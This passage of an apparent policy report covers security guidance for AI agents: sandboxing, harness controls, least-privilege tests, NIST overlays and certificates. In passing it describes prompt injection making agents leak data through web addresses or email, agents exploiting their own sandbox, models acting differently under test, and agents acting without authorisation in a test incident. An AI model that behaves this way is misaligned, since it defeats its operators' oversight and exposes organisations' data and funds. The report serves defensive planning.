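The other central position is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The agencies also suggest considering simpler options, including abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it. In their view, agents may behave unexpectedly and nobody can yet test them well, so it makes sense to use them only where failures would do little harm.

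The rule is less clear about what it permits. The Australian Signals Directorate document does not define a low-risk task, although it recommends classifying an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, drafting a reminder about an overdue form is low-risk but approving a payment is not, so the organisation in the purchasing scenario broke the rule by installing the agent. The "non-sensitive" condition is harder to satisfy. Almost every work inbox contains something confidential, so a strict reading would bar agents from reading them and exclude many of the agents that organisations most want.

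The agencies don't seem to follow the strict reading themselves. They open by saying that agents increasingly support critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend combining human approval with agreement among several agents for "high stakes actions", which would be pointless if agents never took any. Their conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which suggests that riskier ones may follow. The guidance is probably best read as telling organisations to start with low-risk work and to have good evidence before going further, but an organisation could find sentences in it to support a stricter or a looser reading.

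The agencies have not dropped the rule. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), appeared in July and still contained the word "only" after a revision in September. The rule fits awkwardly with ASD's separate encouragement to use AI in cyber defence, where agents need a lot of access to be useful.

### What the agencies admit is immature

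The agencies acknowledge that standards are immature, security tools have gaps, and shared knowledge of threats is limited. According to the Australian Signals Directorate document, existing catalogues of attacks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks that are unique to agents. Its example is a 2025 list from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer body that publishes widely used lists of software risks. The gap may be closing, because the document's reading list includes a newer OWASP list for agents.

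Evaluations are the most serious weakness. The agencies say that test results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and capture only part of what happens in real use, so they consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Models that behave differently when they appear to be under test make validation harder still.

This undermines some of the agencies' other advice. They tell organisations to widen an agent's access gradually, using continuous evaluation to decide when. If the evaluations are unreliable, an agent could pass every test, receive more access and then fail in a way that no test covered. Gradual deployment is still better than sudden deployment, since early mistakes do less harm and the organisation learns from watching the agent do real work. But months without an incident are weak evidence that the agent can withstand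 an attack, because attackers may not have tried yet.

The agencies' partial answer is to study the whole system instead of testing each component. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A team using it starts from the losses it wants to avoid and works out which actions, in which circumstances, could lead to them. For the purchasing agent, the team would look at the combination of an unchecked tool and the power to pay, neither of which looks alarming alone. The method needs skilled people and a lot of time, so it suits a bank or a power company better than a small firm.

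Some of the recommended practices also depend on technology that most buyers cannot yet obtain. The agencies suggest scoring agents for trustworthiness, using interpretability tools to observe the reasoning behind decisions, and requiring cryptographic proof that agents are running unmodified code. Interpretability tools are meant to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which most customers cannot see. The agencies list these practices alongside basic advice on passwords and permissions, without distinguishing between the two.

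### The NCSC's August advice

*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 on agents that operate with significant autonomy. The agency cited several recent incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. In one test incident that summer, OpenAI models accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

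The May document tells organisations to keep agents to low-risk work, but the August advice accepts that some agents will have access to live systems and act with little human involvement, and tells their owners to match the safeguards to the risk. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that an organisation should decide how much autonomy the task needs before it chooses any controls, and should write down the "red lines" the agent must not cross.

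The NCSC distinguishes three degrees of oversight. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and with a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the agent's actions. Having a human on the loop only works if the agent is slow enough to watch. The May guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and in that case the person on the loop may see the damage only after it is done.

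The most specific part concerns the sandbox, a closed-off environment that controls what an agent can reach. The NCSC says agents should always run in one. It sets out four levels of network access, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists:

| Level | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
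| 3 | Only the service that runs the AI model |
| 4 | Nothing external; the model runs inside the sandbox |

A purchasing agent that writes to suppliers could not work at level 3 or 4, so level 2 is the realistic choice. Heaton argues that level 2 closes a leak that many people overlook. An agent with read-only access can still leak private data, because a hidden instruction can make it add that data to the address of the next web page it visits. An approved list blocks visits to an attacker's website, but data can still leak if the list includes an email server that will deliver a message to anyone. The organisation would have to restrict the recipients as well.

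The NCSC proposes a similar scale for the computers that agents run on, from no separation up to dedicated hardware. It warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandbox, so one layer is not enough for risky work. It also covers credentials in more detail than the May guidance did. A separate program can add the password to a request after the agent has sent it, so the agent never holds the password and cannot leak it.

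Other points in Turner's account reflect how agents behave in practice. During a long task, the software may compress earlier text to save space, which can remove an important restriction. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns organisations not to rely on instructions alone. It also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when people are around to notice problems. Finally, it wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent has contacted their systems, which would help victims contact the organisation responsible.

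Finally, an organisation must "always be able to 'pull the plug'". Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough, so the NCSC advises preparing to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. In the purchasing example, this would stop further payments within moments if somebody had noticed the fraud and had the authority to act at that hour.

### The software around the model

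The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) later work concentrates on the harness, the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model its instructions and material, runs the tools it calls and keeps track of the job. In a July 2026 update, ASD described harnesses as increasingly important to cyber security, and in September it issued guidance on how they affect security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that ASD was urging organisations to put controls in the harness.

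The reasoning starts from how language models work. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who is really asking, but a language model receives everything as text and has no dependable way to do this. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues more formally that training can lower the success rate of attacks but cannot guarantee that a model will refuse an attacker's carefully worded, unauthorised request.

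The harness can provide firmer guarantees because a model cannot pay anyone by itself. It produces text that requests a payment, and the harness either passes the request to the finance system or refuses it. An attacker may manipulate the model into ignoring an instruction such as "never pay a new account without approval", but if the harness enforces that rule in ordinary code, it blocks any unapproved payment to a new account, whatever the model outputs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes a similar control for data, in which the software limits each search to what the current user is allowed to see before any results reach the model.

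Harness controls also have weaknesses. A rule stops only what its author foresaw, so a payment of a normal amount to a dishonest but long-standing supplier would pass. Harnesses are programs, so they have bugs. An organisation that buys a finished agent may be unable to see or change its harness. The Frontier Model Forum treats suppliers of tools and harnesses as a separate group from developers and deployers, so the customer has one more company to question when something fails.

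The technical argument for ASD and the NCSC's view of prompt injection is persuasive. If they are right, the May guidance's advice to filter out malicious instructions deserves less weight than its advice on permissions. Filters are still worth having because they stop some attacks, but an organisation should plan as if an attack will eventually get through. The NCSC suggests that a system that cannot tolerate this may be a poor use of a language model.

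### How much can a security team act on?

A competent team could start on a fair amount of this guidance straight away. It could give each agent its own account, replace permanent keys with short-lived ones, limit network access, protect the logs and require approval for payments. These steps are well understood, and a team can tell when it has completed them. The NCSC's network levels are especially useful because two people assessing the same agent should agree on its level.

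The guidance leaves most questions of degree to the organisation, and people may disagree on the answers. These questions include which tasks are low-risk, how many approval requests a person can handle before they stop reading them, and how long an agent must behave well before it gets more access. Much of this is unavoidable, since a hospital and a furniture shop should not give the same answers. But the agencies could have helped more by listing a dozen common uses of agents, each with a suggested risk rating and matching controls. That would save thousands of organisations from working them out separately.

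Some governments have begun to give more specific guidance for their own systems. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to the government's AI technical standard. It requires that authorised staff be able to monitor an agent in real time, adjust its actions and stop it. ASD has also been adding numbered AI controls to its Information Security Manual, as IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes. In the US, the standards body NIST is preparing control overlays for AI, which should give organisations something closer to a checklist.

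A list of more than 100 practices is of little direct use to a small firm that buys its agents ready-made. Heaton, whose company advises such firms, turns the NCSC's advice into questions for the vendor: which network level the agent runs at, whose identity it uses and whether it can have its own, what it logs and whether the customer can see the logs, and how the customer turns it off. A firm without security staff could easily email these questions, but it would still need someone to judge the answers and a way to refuse the product if they were bad.

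## How can general advice become requirements that can be checked?

Least privilege is good advice, but two assessors could disagree about whether a purchasing agent's owner has followed it. To be checkable, the principle must first be turned into a control that states what a particular system must and must not do. The control then needs a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. A certificate means little unless the system has passed such a test. Most official advice on agents still offers only principles.

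The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, is making the most detailed attempt to turn general advice into requirements that can be checked. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) explained that existing guidelines are often very general and that organisations need guidelines that assessors can apply consistently.

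### The catalogue and the overlays

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Least privilege is control AC-6, and its text, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent is such a process, so the catalogue already covered agents when they came to market, but it does not specify what access an agent should have.

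Many of the controls contain blanks that the organisation fills in, and an auditor then checks whether it has done what it specified. For example, one addition to AC-6, set out in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Least Privilege*, requires an organisation to review privileges for the roles and at the frequency it chooses, and to remove any that are no longer needed. NIST also publishes baselines, ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm.

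NIST explains that whoever writes an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in some of the blanks. In the four-step method that Pillitteri and Vassilev describe, a team defines a use of AI, assesses what could go wrong, chooses and adapts controls to match, and then compares them with what the organisation already has. Their example is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to make it produce errors or to plant a hidden back door. They match it with at least eleven existing controls, including least privilege, integrity checks on software and checks on suppliers. The last step is meant to expose gaps. For example, an organisation that already runs integrity checks on its software may find that nobody has extended them to model files.

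NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI:

- **Generative AI assistants**, such as a chatbot that summarises internal documents for staff.
- **Predictive AI**, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down or screens job applicants.
- **A single agent**, for which the concept paper's example, according to ExecutiveGov, is an office assistant that creates calendar entries and streamlines routine work.
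- **Several agents** working together.
- **AI development**, with controls for the firms that build the systems.

The overlays are voluntary, and MeriTalk reported that NIST expects safeguards such as access control and incident response to be in place already. In the draft material, NIST goes further and assumes that the organisation has implemented the whole moderate baseline, although it has asked for comments on that assumption. Many firms lack even an incident plan and would have to do that more basic work first.

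### Sixteen months without a public draft

NIST (2025) released the concept paper on 14 August 2025 and hoped to publish a first overlay for comment early in the fiscal year that began that October. Instead, in January 2026, it issued an annotated outline for a workshop. In the outline, NIST (2026) set a new target of April to June for drafts of two volumes, a general introduction and the overlay for predictive AI. Both were still being drafted on 5 May, according to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

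NIST had not followed the January outline with a public draft by 2 December 2026, when its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the outline as the latest text. The project's new name follows a change in official US terminology. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The last planned volume covers both single agents and groups of agents.

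This order is hard to justify by need, although the format is presumably easier to work out for predictive AI. Demand for the agent overlay is strong. A NIST request for information on agent security drew more than 500 responses, which will inform the overlay. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific overlay or profile among the most frequent requests in the filings it examined.

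The outline gives some idea of what an overlay will contain, using eleven controls as examples. Six of them are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that had met the baseline would have to add them. However, NIST changed only the explanatory discussion for ten of the eleven. For the other, on scanning for vulnerabilities, it filled in a blank but did not otherwise alter the requirement.

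The new discussion in the least-privilege entry usefully extends the control to AI agents and other software identities. But it suggests that organisations "consider assigning unique, non-shared identities" to the parts of a predictive system. An organisation could consider this, decide against it and still comply. NIST offered these entries only to illustrate the level of detail it had in mind, so later drafts may be firmer. If they aren't, the overlays will help security teams interpret controls more than they help auditors decide who has met them.

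### Least privilege as a pass-or-fail test

NIST has not published least-privilege wording for a single agent, so the example below is an illustration. It uses the safer form of the purchasing agent, which prepares payments for a person to approve. The structure comes from the SP 800-53 controls. Several of the measures, such as credentials that expire quickly, appear in NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a May working session on agents.

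| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Control | The purchasing agent has an identity that no person or other agent shares. It can read contracts, orders and supplier records, and create draft payments. It cannot approve payments, change suppliers' bank details, alter contracts or delete logs. |
| Settings | The agent's credentials expire after 60 minutes. The finance manager reviews its permissions every 30 days, and also whenever it gains a tool or the vendor changes the model. |
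| Evidence | Permission lists exported from each connected system; the credential settings; dated records of each review and what it removed; logs of refused requests. |
| Test | In a test copy of the systems, the auditor uses the agent's credentials to attempt each of the four forbidden actions. The auditor then attempts a permitted action with a credential issued 61 minutes earlier. |
| Pass | The systems refuse and log all five attempts, the exported permissions match the approved list, and the manager has carried out every review on time. |
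| Fail | The agent's owner misses any one of these conditions. |

The numbers are a matter of choice, but once the organisation has written them down, two auditors should reach the same result.

The auditor sends the forbidden requests straight to the finance system because its refusal does not depend on the model. If the auditor asked the agent to make the requests, a refusal would show only that the model declined on that occasion. The auditor also wants permission lists exported from the live systems, because a written policy records only what somebody intended. The auditor should also check that the test copy has the same settings as the live system.

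NIST's assessment procedures for existing controls combine examining records, interviewing people and testing systems. In a related publication, NIST lets the customer decide how thorough an assessment should be and allows independent third parties to carry it out. Interviews can reveal problems that records don't show, such as a finance manager who signs a monthly review without understanding it.

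An agent can pass the test and still have more access than it needs. The auditor can confirm that its permissions match the approved list, but deciding whether the list could be shorter takes judgement. The organisation could make part of that judgement checkable by requiring the removal of any permission the agent has not used for 90 days. This would catch a lot of excess access, but it would also occasionally remove a permission the agent needs only at the end of the financial year.

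A hijacked agent could also do harm while staying within its limits, for instance by drafting a fraudulent payment that a hurried manager approves. Human approval therefore needs its own test. An auditor could add a few drafts with altered bank details to the queue and count how many the approver catches.

### The other main instruments

NIST's other large project is the Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as managing the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware, but leaves the method open. The profile applies these outcomes to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16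 December 2025. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and its status on NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, was still "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November 2026.

The draft ranked each outcome from 1 to 3 by urgency. Commenters found the ranking unclear, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April session proposed dropping it. NIST argued that priorities differ between organisations such as a hospital and a retailer, and that a low rank might make it harder for a security team to get funding for something its organisation badly needs. Both points are fair, but without a ranking a small team would face a long list with no indication of where to start, which is already the main problem with the five countries' joint guidance on agents. NIST could have kept a short list of things that nearly everyone should do first. It considered adding a level like this but preferred no ranking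 at all.

The UK took a quicker route. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, with 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. It addresses AI developers and the "system operators" that deploy AI, who include many adopting organisations. The code separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), which makes it easier to check than most guidance. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body whose members include companies and governments, turned the code into a technical specification that April. It developed the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. ETSI does not issue certificates, but an assessor or a large customer can use the standard as a checklist.

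Of the instruments covered here, ISO/IEC 42001 is the one with an established certificate. This international standard, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. An accredited certification body checks that the organisation meets these requirements and normally issues a certificate for three years, with a smaller audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies.

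Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so both the vendor of a purchasing agent and its customer could hold a certificate. The certificate shows that the holder has a system for identifying and managing risks, but auditors look at samples and do not test every agent. A certified company could still have an agent with far too much access, particularly if the certificate's scope leaves out the department that uses the agent. Buyers should therefore read the scope before relying on a certificate.

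ISO/IEC 27090, which was still in draft in 2025, deals more directly with attacks on AI systems. It is written as guidance, so organisations could use it to choose controls but could not be certified against it.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who can be certified | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Specific controls for five uses of AI | Nobody | Outline from January 2026; no public draft by 2 December |
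| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes for AI systems, AI in defence and AI-enabled attacks | Nobody | Preliminary draft from December 2025, under review |
| UK code of practice | 13 principles for securing AI systems | Nobody | Published in January 2025; voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The code's principles as detailed requirements | ETSI certifies nobody; outside assessors can check against it | European Standard, announced in January 2026 |
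| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Organisations that develop or use AI | Published in December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on security threats to AI systems | Nobody | In draft in 2025 |

The established certificate in the table covers management, and the instrument that would specify controls for a single agent has no public draft. A buyer who wants proof that a particular agent is properly restricted still has to test it or pay someone else to.

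The US government's FedRAMP programme, which authorises cloud services for federal use and takes its controls from SP 800-53, could eventually help to fill the gap. If FedRAMP adopted the agent overlay, vendors would have a strong commercial reason to meet it, and private customers could benefit from the same assessments.

### Why agent identity needs agreement between vendors

Several of the conditions in the purchasing example are beyond the adopting organisation's control. The organisation can decide that the agent should draft payments but not approve them. It cannot carry out that decision if the finance software has a single permission for both. The vendor has to offer a narrower permission, and the agent has to be able to request it.

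Identity raises the same difficulty. An employee often connects an agent to her work account through OAuth, the permission system also involved in the Vercel breach. The agent receives a token, a digital pass that other software accepts on her behalf. If the token carries only her name, the finance system records that she created the payment, even if the agent did. NIST warns in its May slides that when agents use human credentials, the result is a loss of "non-repudiation", the ability to prove who did something. The employee could be blamed for a payment she never saw, or could make one herself and blame the agent.

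A technical remedy has existed since 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, published an extension to OAuth that lets a token name both a person and the program acting for them. This helps only if every system that handles the token supports it. The login service must issue a token with both names, the agent must pass it on intact, and the finance system must read and log the agent's name and apply the right limits. These products often come from different companies, and if one drops the agent's name, the systems after it have no record of the agent.

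NIST has a project on how organisations can identify agents, grant them rights, link them to the people they act for, log what they do and trace the data they used. Besides OAuth, it is examining several other existing standards, each of which covers part of the problem:

- **OpenID Connect** builds on OAuth to confirm who is logging in.
- **SPIFFE** gives a running program an identity that other programs can verify, without a permanent password.
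- **SCIM** creates, updates and removes accounts across different companies' products.
- **The Model Context Protocol (MCP)** gives AI systems a common way to connect to tools and data.

Suppose a security team finds that someone has hijacked the purchasing agent. If the systems are compatible, the team could disable one identity and have every connected product close the agent's account, instead of logging in to the email, finance and contract systems in turn while the attacker keeps using the rest. NIST's project aims to produce detailed instructions for organisations and to report problems to the bodies that maintain the standards.

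Each adopter's own good practice is even less sufficient when its agent deals with another organisation. If the purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, each side needs to know which company the other represents and what it has authority to agree to, and neither can settle this with an internal policy. The Better Identity Coalition argued that discussion of agent security should begin with identity, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Separate permissions, useful logs and a quick way to disable an agent do all depend on knowing which agent is acting, though the coalition could be expected to take this view because it promotes better identity systems.

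Vendors want their agents to work with customers' existing software, but a vendor that also sells email and finance software has less reason to make rivals' agents work equally well with it. Large customers can reduce this problem by asking for common standards when they buy.

### Can standards keep up with the models?

The main objection to this approach is that standards take years to write, while AI models change in months. NIST's overlays are good evidence for this. Developers have released several generations of models since the concept paper appeared, and NIST still has not published a draft overlay for comment. Even the UK code, which went to ETSI as a finished text and became a technical specification in about three months, took most of another year to become a European Standard.

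One way to keep standards from becoming outdated is to write them in terms of outcomes. For example, a requirement that an organisation can stop any agent within five minutes should last because it does not mention a model or a product. However, an outcome can be too general to test. A requirement to "maintain appropriate oversight" would not go out of date, but no auditor could fail an organisation for breaching it. NIST accepted some of this trade-off when it dropped the rankings from the Cyber AI Profile, partly because they could date the document.

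The blanks in SP 800-53 are a better compromise than vague wording. The duty to review privileges can stay the same for a decade while the interval falls from a year to a month or a day. A standards body could put recommended values in a short annex and update it often without reopening the main text, and an auditor would still have a definite number to check. This works for time limits and access lists, but less well for properties that are themselves uncertain, such as a model's resistance to prompt injection.

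Others want to revise the standards more often. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's submission warns that frameworks that rarely change will fall behind, and asks for early publication and frequent updates. NIST has done roughly this with its catalogue of attacks on AI. The overlays rely on the 2025 edition, and on 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a new draft that concentrates on agents, with comments due by 18 December. The agent overlay will presumably need to use the new edition, so revising one document creates work on another. Organisations also dislike standards that keep changing. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records that participants in NIST's January workshop raised the issue of the profile's stability over time. Fixed revision dates would help, because firms could at least plan for them.

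The most convincing reply is that much of the necessary material already exists. NIST and the five countries' cyber agencies expect the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for other software, and the purchasing agent's test does not depend on how a language model works.

Reuse leaves some problems unsolved. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. If a purchasing agent uses its legitimate access to order 10,000 chairs instead of ten, the organisation might not start its incident procedure. Researchers at Princeton identified another gap in how to evaluate reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that range runs from ten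 failures a day to one every ten days. A standard could require either figure, but an auditor would need an agreed way to count failures and a very large number of trials to confirm the stricter one.

The objection is therefore much stronger for some requirements than for others. Standards bodies could publish requirements for permissions, identities, logs and shutdown now, because the next model is unlikely to make them obsolete. Tests of a model's behaviour are less settled, so it makes sense to publish provisional methods and expect to replace them. Waiting until a single document can cover both would delay the requirements that could be useful now.

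### What a certificate proves after the model changes

If the vendor replaces the model inside the purchasing agent a month after the agent passes an audit, some of the auditor's evidence remains valid. The finance system still blocks the agent from approving payments, because that limit never depended on the model. The auditor should confirm that the update did not add tools or permissions, but does not need to start again.

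Evidence about behaviour goes out of date much faster. If the old model resisted 95 of 100 prompt injection attempts, that is only weak evidence of how the new one will perform. The new model may resist more attacks overall but fail against one that the old model resisted. It may also use its tools in new ways, so that permissions that once seemed harmless become risky in combination. To be accurate, a certificate for these tests would need to name the model version and expire when that version is replaced.

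An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains formally valid when a company releases a new model, because it never covered any particular one. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025 and has released many new models since. The certificate is evidence that the company had a process for managing AI risks at the time of the audit, but not of how a newly released model responds to a malicious invoice.

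Under the UK code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help system operators prepare, for example by offering early access or by keeping versions separate so that customers can choose when to switch. NIST's January outline calls for vulnerability scans after "significant AI model or pipeline changes". Deciding which changes are significant could be difficult, since NIST also warns in the outline that minor configuration changes could greatly alter how a predictive model behaves. A safer rule would be to run a small set of tests after every change and a larger set if any result differs from before.

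NIST (2026) also offers a theoretical argument for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The argument relies on a mathematical proof, announced in June 2026, that extends to AI the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. On that view, a certificate that rests on one round of testing is a weak basis for trust even if the vendor never changes the model, because attackers can keep looking for what the testers missed.

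Organisations can practically check some controls continuously. A NIST call for comments describes a draft method for identifying which SP 800-53 controls organisations can test as part of continuous monitoring. In the purchasing example, software could compare the agent's permissions with the approved list every night and raise an alarm if they differed. It could also flag credentials that have passed their time limit. Skilled red teaming costs too much to run every night, but a vendor could repeat a fixed set of known attacks before each release and send customers the results.

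Useful contract terms include notice before a model changes, a period when the old version stays available, and a list of the tests the vendor has rerun. A small firm that cannot negotiate these terms can still repeat its own permission test after each update, provided the vendor tells it about the update.

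## Is there too much guidance, and does it agree?

The fullest attempt to measure the volume of guidance comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) collected 52 documents on how organisations should manage AI and related technology, published by government agencies, standards bodies, industry associations, think tanks and universities. A follow-up, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), put the total number of recommendations at 7,741, or about 149 per document. Spending three minutes on each would take one person roughly ten working weeks.

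The researchers reduced the 7,741 recommendations to 258 using quantitative and qualitative methods, including clustering (grouping similar items), and developed ways to validate the result. CSET estimates that an organisation would need at least seven existing frameworks, containing more than 900 recommendations, to cover the same material. The 900 figure is a fairer measure of the excess than 7,741, because no organisation would try to follow all 52 documents. Even an organisation that chose its frameworks well would have to read about three and a half times as many recommendations as it needed.

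Not all of this guidance concerns security, so a security manager has less to consider than the totals suggest. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* lists 34 topics, of which ten come under security and four under detection and response. The rest include fairness, privacy and workforce training. But a new count of the guidance would be higher, because the study appeared in September 2025, before the five countries' joint guidance on agents, the NCSC's interim advice and most of NIST's work on overlays.

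The CSET team also gave each of the 258 recommendations an "AI score", which shows the extent to which it came from guidance written specifically for AI. An organisation that already has a security programme can start with the high-scoring recommendations to find what AI adds to its existing work.

### Overlap is not agreement

Each of the 258 recommendations combines, on average, 30 original ones. This overlap is only partial evidence that the experts agree. Guidance writers read and borrow from one another, so 30 versions of the same advice may represent far fewer than 30 independent judgements. Merging can also hide disagreement. If one document recommends reviewing an agent's permissions every month and another every year, an editor can combine them as "review permissions regularly", which both authors would accept but which leaves the security team to choose an interval.

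Crichton and colleagues do count conflict among the five faults they find in existing guidance:

- There is too much of it, and the amount keeps growing.
- It comes from many sources, which often overlap and sometimes conflict.
- Much of it is hard for organisations to understand.
- It sets goals without explaining how to meet them.
- It gives the same advice to organisations with very different needs.

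They designed the 258 recommendations to help with the first three. Their 2026 guide addresses the fourth by linking the recommendations to practical steps, using more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources. They acknowledge that the fifth remains, and plan further work on particular uses of AI. The recommendations and the guide add two more documents to an excess of guidance, but a good summary can replace a lot of reading if somebody keeps it up to date. The team stopped collecting resources in late 2025 and describes the guide as a snapshot.

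### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk leaves the documents as they are and shows where their requirements match. Suppose a company has records showing that it reviews its purchasing agent's permissions every month, as one framework requires. If a foreign customer then asks it to meet another framework, the company can use the crosswalk to find the matching requirement and submit the same records.

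Someone must first compare the two frameworks and decide whether each pair of clauses matches fully, partly or not at all. A partial match is useful only if the table explains what is missing. Partial matches also can't be safely chained together, because if framework A partly matches B, and B partly matches C, A and C may have nothing in common.

A fairly simple example from Australia connects two versions of the same government's advice. In September 2024 the government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails". In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) replaced it with six practices. The centre had always planned to extend the standard to AI developers, and most of the businesses it consulted wanted something more streamlined and easier to act on. The new guidance kept the old practices but rearranged them, so an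 organisation that had arranged its records by the 2024 numbering needed a way to find the new numbers.

An appendix provides one, in a table of more than a hundred lines. A few of them show the different kinds of match:

| 2024 standard | 2025 guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | 1.1.2 | One clause matches one clause |
| 3.1.3, 3.1.6, 3.1.7 and 3.2.2 | 5.4.1 c | Four clauses become one |
| 2.2.5 | 2.1.5, 2.1.6 and 3.2.3 a–g | One clause is now in three places |
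| 7.1.5 | 2.4.2 | The new document has no clause 2.4.2 |

The second row matters most for security. Under clause 5.4.1 c, organisations should make their cyber security processes cover the risks AI adds, such as a system that exposes sensitive information or bypasses security controls. They should also apply the Essential Eight, Australia's standard set of basic protections. A company with separate evidence for each of the four old clauses can file it all under the new one, but evidence for 5.4.1 c may not satisfy all four old clauses.

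The last row is one of several mistakes. At least seven entries point to headings that do not exist in the October 2025 document, probably because the centre renumbered a draft without correcting the table. The centre also refers readers to a crosswalk for matches with international standards, but the one in the appendix covers only the two Australian texts. These are small faults in a helpful document, but if one body can cite its own clauses wrongly within a single publication, crosswalks between frameworks that different bodies revise on different dates will need regular maintenance.

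Such crosswalks are also harder to build. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a proposal for AI in transport systems, combines 154 items from three frameworks into 12 controls. The frameworks are ISO/IEC 42001, the European Union's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Their requirements on risk management fit together well, but some procedural duties do not, so the proposal lists these separately, which adds work beyond the 12 controls. Keeping them separate seems right, because a company with an excellent risk process can still break the law by skipping a particular legal step.

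Without a crosswalk, teams tend to repeat each other's work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes organisations where the security team follows ISO/IEC 42001, engineers and risk managers use the NIST framework, and lawyers interpret the AI Act on their own. Each group may keep its own inventory of AI systems and list of risks. Separate inventories could be dangerous in an emergency. If the lawyers know about an agent that is missing from the security team's inventory, the people who need to shut it down may not know it exists.

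### When "AI" became "SI"

Anyone writing a crosswalk also has to work out whether two documents use different words for the same thing. This became harder on 29 September 2026, when President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, policies, websites and other non-statutory documents.

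For now the order changes only the name. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, explains that SI includes everything in the existing legal definition of AI. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and agency documents keep their wording unless someone amends them.

NIST applied the order to its control overlays on 20 October. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the COSAiS project is now called COSIS, but its earlier documents have not changed. The project page therefore describes a planned overlay for "predictive SI", while the draft outline it offers for that overlay uses the term "predictive AI".

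The new term invites misunderstanding because most people take "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any human. A manager in the UK or Australia who sees a control overlay for super intelligence systems could reasonably assume that it does not apply to the office chatbot. Someone who searches new US documents for "artificial intelligence" may miss them, and a supplier may wonder whether a contract clause about "AI systems" covers a product that a federal agency calls an SI system. The order keeps the old definition, which suggests that it does, but clarifying this in the contract would cost less than a dispute.

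Organisations that match US requirements to others can deal with this fairly easily by treating the two terms as equivalent in their crosswalks, recording the date they did so, and matching requirements by control number. Least privilege is still AC-6 in NIST's catalogue.

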